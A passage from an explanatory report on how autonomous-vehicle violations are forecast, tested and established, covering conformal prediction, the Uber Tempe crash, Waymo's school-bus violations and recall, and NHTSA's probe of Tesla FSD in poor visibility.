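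which is negative while the aircraft is safe, the opposite sign to the margin used so far. The monitor receives recent values of $y$, the network's recent outputs, and fixed conditions such as cloud cover. It does not need to see inside the network, which matters because manufacturers often buy such components from suppliers.

The monitor predicts a range of future values and bases its warnings on the pessimistic end. Suppose the aircraft is 3.8 m from the line, so $y$ is −1.2 m. The median forecast for two seconds ahead might be −0.5 m, but if one forecast in twenty is above +0.2 m, the monitor could already raise a warning.

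They compared four kinds of forecasting network on the aircraft and on a lane-keeping car. The Temporal Fusion Transformer was the most accurate when it looked only as far ahead as the system needed to react, and it was fast and small enough for practical use. The training examples came from simulations of the complete system, so the monitor depended on many earlier runs. The monitor also needs an accurate current value of $y$. If the example car calculated its distance to the vehicle in front from the same detector that had missed that vehicle, the forecast would also be wrong.

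*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) uses forecasts to find failures during testing. Its tool, Foresee, finds near misses in simulated drives that ended without a collision by projecting the vehicles' movements. It cuts out the few seconds around each near miss, makes a small change, such as replacing another car with a faster model, and runs the short scenario again. Foresee found up to 38% more failures than choosing the moments with SelfOracle, and 129% more than choosing them at random.

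Foresee reports a failure only when the new simulation ends in a collision; a forecast alone does not count. That collision happens in the changed scenario, not in the original drive. A warning in a real car is harder to confirm. If the car brakes in response and no violation follows, nobody can tell from that run whether the warning prevented one or was a false alarm.

### Guarantees for forecasts

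Conformal prediction adds a statistical guarantee to a forecast, whatever kind of model produced it. Suppose developers have trained a model to forecast the smallest margin in the rest of a run. They then take 99 further runs that the model has not seen and calculate how far each forecast was too optimistic. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and, for a 95% guarantee, take the one in position

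$$\lceil (n+1) \times 0.95 \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.95 \rceil = 95.$$

If that error is 0.8 m, the monitor subtracts it from every later forecast. A forecast margin of 1.2 m gives a lower limit of 0.4 m, so the car continues. A forecast margin of 0.5 m gives a lower limit of −0.3 m, so the monitor raises a warning. In at least 95% of new runs, the actual margin will be at or above the limit.

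Cairoli and colleagues use this method with networks that imitate slow verification tools. A tool first labels many states as safe or unsafe, counting "unknown" as unsafe, and the network learns to reproduce those labels quickly enough for use during operation. The training examples can come from proofs about a model as well as from runs, but they still have to be labeled before the network can learn from them.

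The guarantee requires the new run and the 99 earlier ones to be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to occur in any order. Calibrating in a dry city and then driving in a rainy one breaks this condition. So does treating successive moments of one drive as separate examples, because they resemble each other.

The 95% guarantee is also an average over all runs. If 5% of runs are rainy, the limit could hold in 97% of dry runs but only 57% of rainy ones. A stronger guarantee needs more calibration runs. Guaranteeing 99.99% would take at least 9,999, or about 35 days of simulation at five minutes per run.

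### When a run is necessary

The claim by Sharifi and colleagues holds in a narrower form. Running the physical system is necessary to establish that it violated its requirement on a particular occasion, and to test whether its sensors, vehicle and surroundings behave as a model assumes. Analysis of a model can establish, without a physical run, whether the model can violate the requirement within a bounded time, unless the analysis returns "unknown".

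The analysis cannot yet do this for a complete self-driving car. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains almost 600 times as many numbers as the colour images in the braking proof, and that proof involved one stationary obstacle and no other traffic. Testers of a car like the one Sharifi and colleagues used therefore still have to run it to find its violations.

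## How violations by deployed vehicles are established

A violation by a self-driving car is harder to prove on a public road than in a simulator, which stores the true position of every road user at every step. The car's log holds only what its sensors and software reported. If the obstacle detector missed the vehicle in front, the log may not contain a gap to compare with the required 1.5 m. Investigators therefore have to assemble the trace from several sources, most of which are usually held by the company that runs the car.

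### Where the evidence comes from

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. On 23 January 2026, a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, struck a child near an elementary school. Waymo told the agency that day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The requirement doesn't cover violations that cause no crash, such as running a red light without hitting anyone, so someone other than the company has to notice them.

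Sometimes a member of the public alleges a violation. In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition that linked to three videos and alleged that Tesla's Robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

A video from the street can show what a car did, but rarely why. A simulator would automatically record most of the data needed to explain it, but for a deployed car the regulator has to get that data from the company. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, asks for video from at least 30 seconds before each suspected violation to at least 30 seconds after it. Waymo also had to supply a matching display of the car's planned path, the paths it predicted for other road users, and everyone's speed. Other questions concern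 remote staff, faults in the car's systems, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD).

The public sees much less than people who have the vehicle logs. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much anyone can learn from the redacted federal records of such crashes. A system may have been engaged without causing the crash, and readers can't investigate further without the logs.

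### Tempe, 2018: a requirement nobody had written

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, examined the car's data and published its report in 2019.

The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept relabelling her as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle, and each time it discarded the earlier positions it needed to predict her path. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but waited a second before responding, a delay Uber had added to stop the car from reacting to false alarms. The car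 was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

Uber's car failed to avoid a pedestrian, but the company had not turned the general duty to avoid pedestrians into a design requirement for people crossing between crosswalks. Testers working from the same design would have had no reason to include such a person, so running more of their tests would not have exposed the omission. The conditions were ordinary, with a dry road and street lighting, and Uber had chosen and mapped the route for testing.

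Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. The company then replayed the recorded sensor data through the new software and told the NTSB that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. At 44 mph, a car covers almost 80 m in four seconds, and braking at 4 m/s² would stop it in less than 50 m.

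Like any test on recorded data, the replay can show when the new software would first have braked, but not what would have happened after that. It also covers only this one crossing, so it can't show how the revised car would respond to other pedestrians.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety operator's failure to watch the road; the operator had been looking at a phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. Investigators can therefore name human error as the main cause even when the automated system also plainly failed.

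### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and state law requires drivers to stop and wait. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

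School bus cameras in Austin, Texas, had already recorded other illegal passes by Waymo cars. The school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Bus drivers had not reported any Waymo cars. The district's police found the violations when the news from Atlanta prompted them to review the footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

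Waymo traced the behaviour to an interaction between two parts of its software. Its cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a bus was in the way, and the car drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that the priority-vehicle feature had existed earlier without causing this.

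Testing of the August release evidently missed the interaction, and a component-level test of the new predictions could easily have missed it too. To catch it, testers would have had to run the whole system in front of a stopped bus long enough to see whether the car remained stopped.

Waymo installed a software fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, after what it described in its report only as "successful validation". Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo planned a recall, and Waymo filed one on 10 December. A recall of this kind is a formal declaration of a defect and its remedy. No car had to go to a garage, because every affected vehicle already had the new software.

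The school district counted five more violations after Waymo wrote on 5 November that the updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the updates failed, because some cars may not have received them until 17 November. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Two or three more violations occurred after the test.

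Even a perfect result in the car park would have established little. If the cars had made 100 independent approaches without a mistake, the probability of a violation could still have been as high as about 3% per approach. At that rate, a fleet that met 100 stopped buses a week would pass about three of them. A car park also lacks the traffic that might cause a car's software to register that the car is blocking someone.

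#### A violation after the fix

One of the later incidents, on 12 January 2026, had a different immediate cause. The NTSB has published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), based partly on video:

1. A school bus stopped on an Austin street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it.
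3. The car asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No".
5. The car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

The November fix was meant to stop the car from giving priority to getting out of the way. It could have worked as intended without preventing this violation. Testing only the software in the car, with a simulated assistant who always answered correctly, would not have revealed the problem either. NHTSA's letter sensibly defines the system under investigation to include whatever contributes to driving, "on or off the vehicle".

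Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car was outside its operational design domain (ODD). It was on a dry street with a 35 mph limit, in daylight and clear weather, where Waymo was offering its driverless service. The district had asked for a narrower ODD, with no Waymo cars on the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo declined. Waymo has accepted a narrower ODD for another fault. After some cars slowed and then drove into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy, according to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026).

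NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, to decide whether the school-bus fix was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. These later incidents are much stronger evidence that the fix was inadequate than the district's five early cases, though they may have several causes. The inquiry itself is not a finding that the fix failed.

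Waymo says it has received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act.

The published counts are hard to reconcile:

| Source | What it counts | Number |
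|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Citations linked to the software fault, 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 |
| School Transportation News | Violations in Austin by mid-January 2026 | 24 |
| Education Week (2026) | Incidents in Austin documented before the NTSB opened its investigation | 23 |
| Claims Journal | Violations documented by schools in Austin and Atlanta | 19 and 6 |
| Bot Mutiny | Austin citations listed in NHTSA's summary, which keeps the total confidential | 8 |

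The differences come partly from dates and partly from definitions. NHTSA's letter covers any car that passes a bus while the stop arm is out or starting to extend. A police officer applying Texas law might not issue a ticket if the arm was only starting to extend. Waymo counted only citations that it attributed to one fault.

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, requires a human driver to watch the road and take over when necessary, so the requirement at issue concerns warning that driver. NHTSA suspects that FSD fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance and fails to alert the driver appropriately.

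NHTSA's investigation began in October 2024 with four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026, the agency moved it to a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis. By then the count had reached nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) closes the first stage, and a document with the same title opens the second. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related.

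FSD relies on cameras alone. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

To decide whether a warning came in time, investigators need to know when the view deteriorated, when the software detected this, when it alerted the driver and when the car hit something. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July, asks Tesla for the intervals between these events but doesn't specify how many seconds of warning would be enough. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react gains nothing from an alert one second before impact, but a five-second warning is harder to judge. Until someone sets a minimum, two investigators could reach different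 verdicts on the same warning.

The letter also counts any crash in which FSD was engaged at some point in the 15 seconds before the crash began. Otherwise, a crash would be left out if the driver grabbed the wheel one second before impact. The letter excludes visibility problems that the car can clear itself, for instance by using its wipers in ordinary rain.

It is less clear whether glare and fog are inside FSD's ODD. The letter quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks Tesla whether this is accurate. If it is, the crashes happened inside the ODD; otherwise, FSD needed to detect that it was leaving its ODD and hand over to the driver in time. Drivers may well rely on the post, although it is a poor substitute for a written ODD.

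NHTSA asks what Tesla's tests contained, including how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the data used to train and test the warning software. It also asks how often the software missed such conditions and how often it raised false alarms. With those figures, NHTSA could tell whether Tesla left these conditions out of its test set or included them but accepted too many misses. NHTSA also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

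Tesla began work on an improved detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. This does not establish that the update would have prevented those three, and it gives no reason to expect a different outcome in the other six. NHTSA did not know which cars had the update when it opened the engineering analysis.

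There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July letter. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but it isn't a finding that the cars are defective.

### What the rules forbid and who decides

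Several bodies can judge the same drive in the United States. Police and courts apply state traffic law. NHTSA decides whether a behaviour is a safety defect, which is one that creates an unreasonable risk, and can demand a recall. The NTSB determines a probable cause and makes recommendations. The company may act first, as Waymo did when its internal safety board decided on the school-bus recall. A traffic ticket requires a driver, so California passed a law that allows its police to send the company a notice of noncompliance instead, starting in July 2026.

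No federal agency approves a car's driving before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights. Tesla did this for its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and began carrying passengers in it commercially on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit of the technical basis for that certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). An audit of equipment standards would not establish whether the car keeps a safe distance or stops for school buses.

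European authorities require approval before deployment. Under an EU regulation adopted in 2022, a manufacturer has to describe the operational design domain (ODD) of a fully automated vehicle and show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk within it. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, checks that its simulations are credible, and has the vehicle tested on tracks and roads. The manufacturer must also report safety problems after approval. As adopted, the regulation covered only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

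Some of the rules are exact enough to give a verdict on a single run. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision is greater than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. This is the time needed to brake at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. If a car travelling at 12 m/s meets another that cuts in at 4 m/s, the limit is about 1.02 seconds, or a gap of 8.1 m. A collision after a cut-in at 9 m breaks the rule, provided the other car's movement was visible early enough. A collision after a cut-in at 7 m does not.

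The wider UN regulation on automated driving, still pending in December 2026, relies more on the manufacturer's safety case. An approval authority will have to judge whether the evidence as a whole is convincing, which leaves more room for disagreement than a formula does.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets its safety standard by comparison with careful and competent human drivers. It also requires a self-driving car to travel "legally", which it defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. One illegal pass of a school bus would therefore not by itself show that a car had failed this test, although the authorities could still investigate and impose penalties. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026.

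### Why a low crash rate does not settle the matter

In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, found that Waymo's vehicles had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo later reported 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

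The company chose the methods and supplied the data for its own cars, and the human benchmark depends on estimates of how many minor crashes go unreported. These choices and estimates alone are unlikely to explain differences this large. Death rates are harder to compare, because Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive more than twice the 127 million miles without a death to show a lower fatality rate than human drivers.

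None of the 12 school-bus violations cited in Waymo's recall report involved a collision, so a crash rate would not include them. Violations per mile can also mislead when a fault appears only in one situation. Suppose a fleet illegally passes 24 stopped school buses in 2,400 encounters, or 1% of them. If it then drives another ten million miles on roads without school buses, its violations per mile will fall, but it will still illegally pass 1% of the stopped buses it encounters. To calculate that percentage, a regulator needs the number of encounters, and NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

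Human drivers often break this rule. Austin's cameras record about 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles, and Waymo's safety board considered human rates before deciding on the recall. These totals don't show whether Waymo's cars do better than human drivers, because they don't include how many encounters each group had. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo car. Texas law required the Waymo car to wait, even if Waymo's cars pass buses less often than human drivers do.
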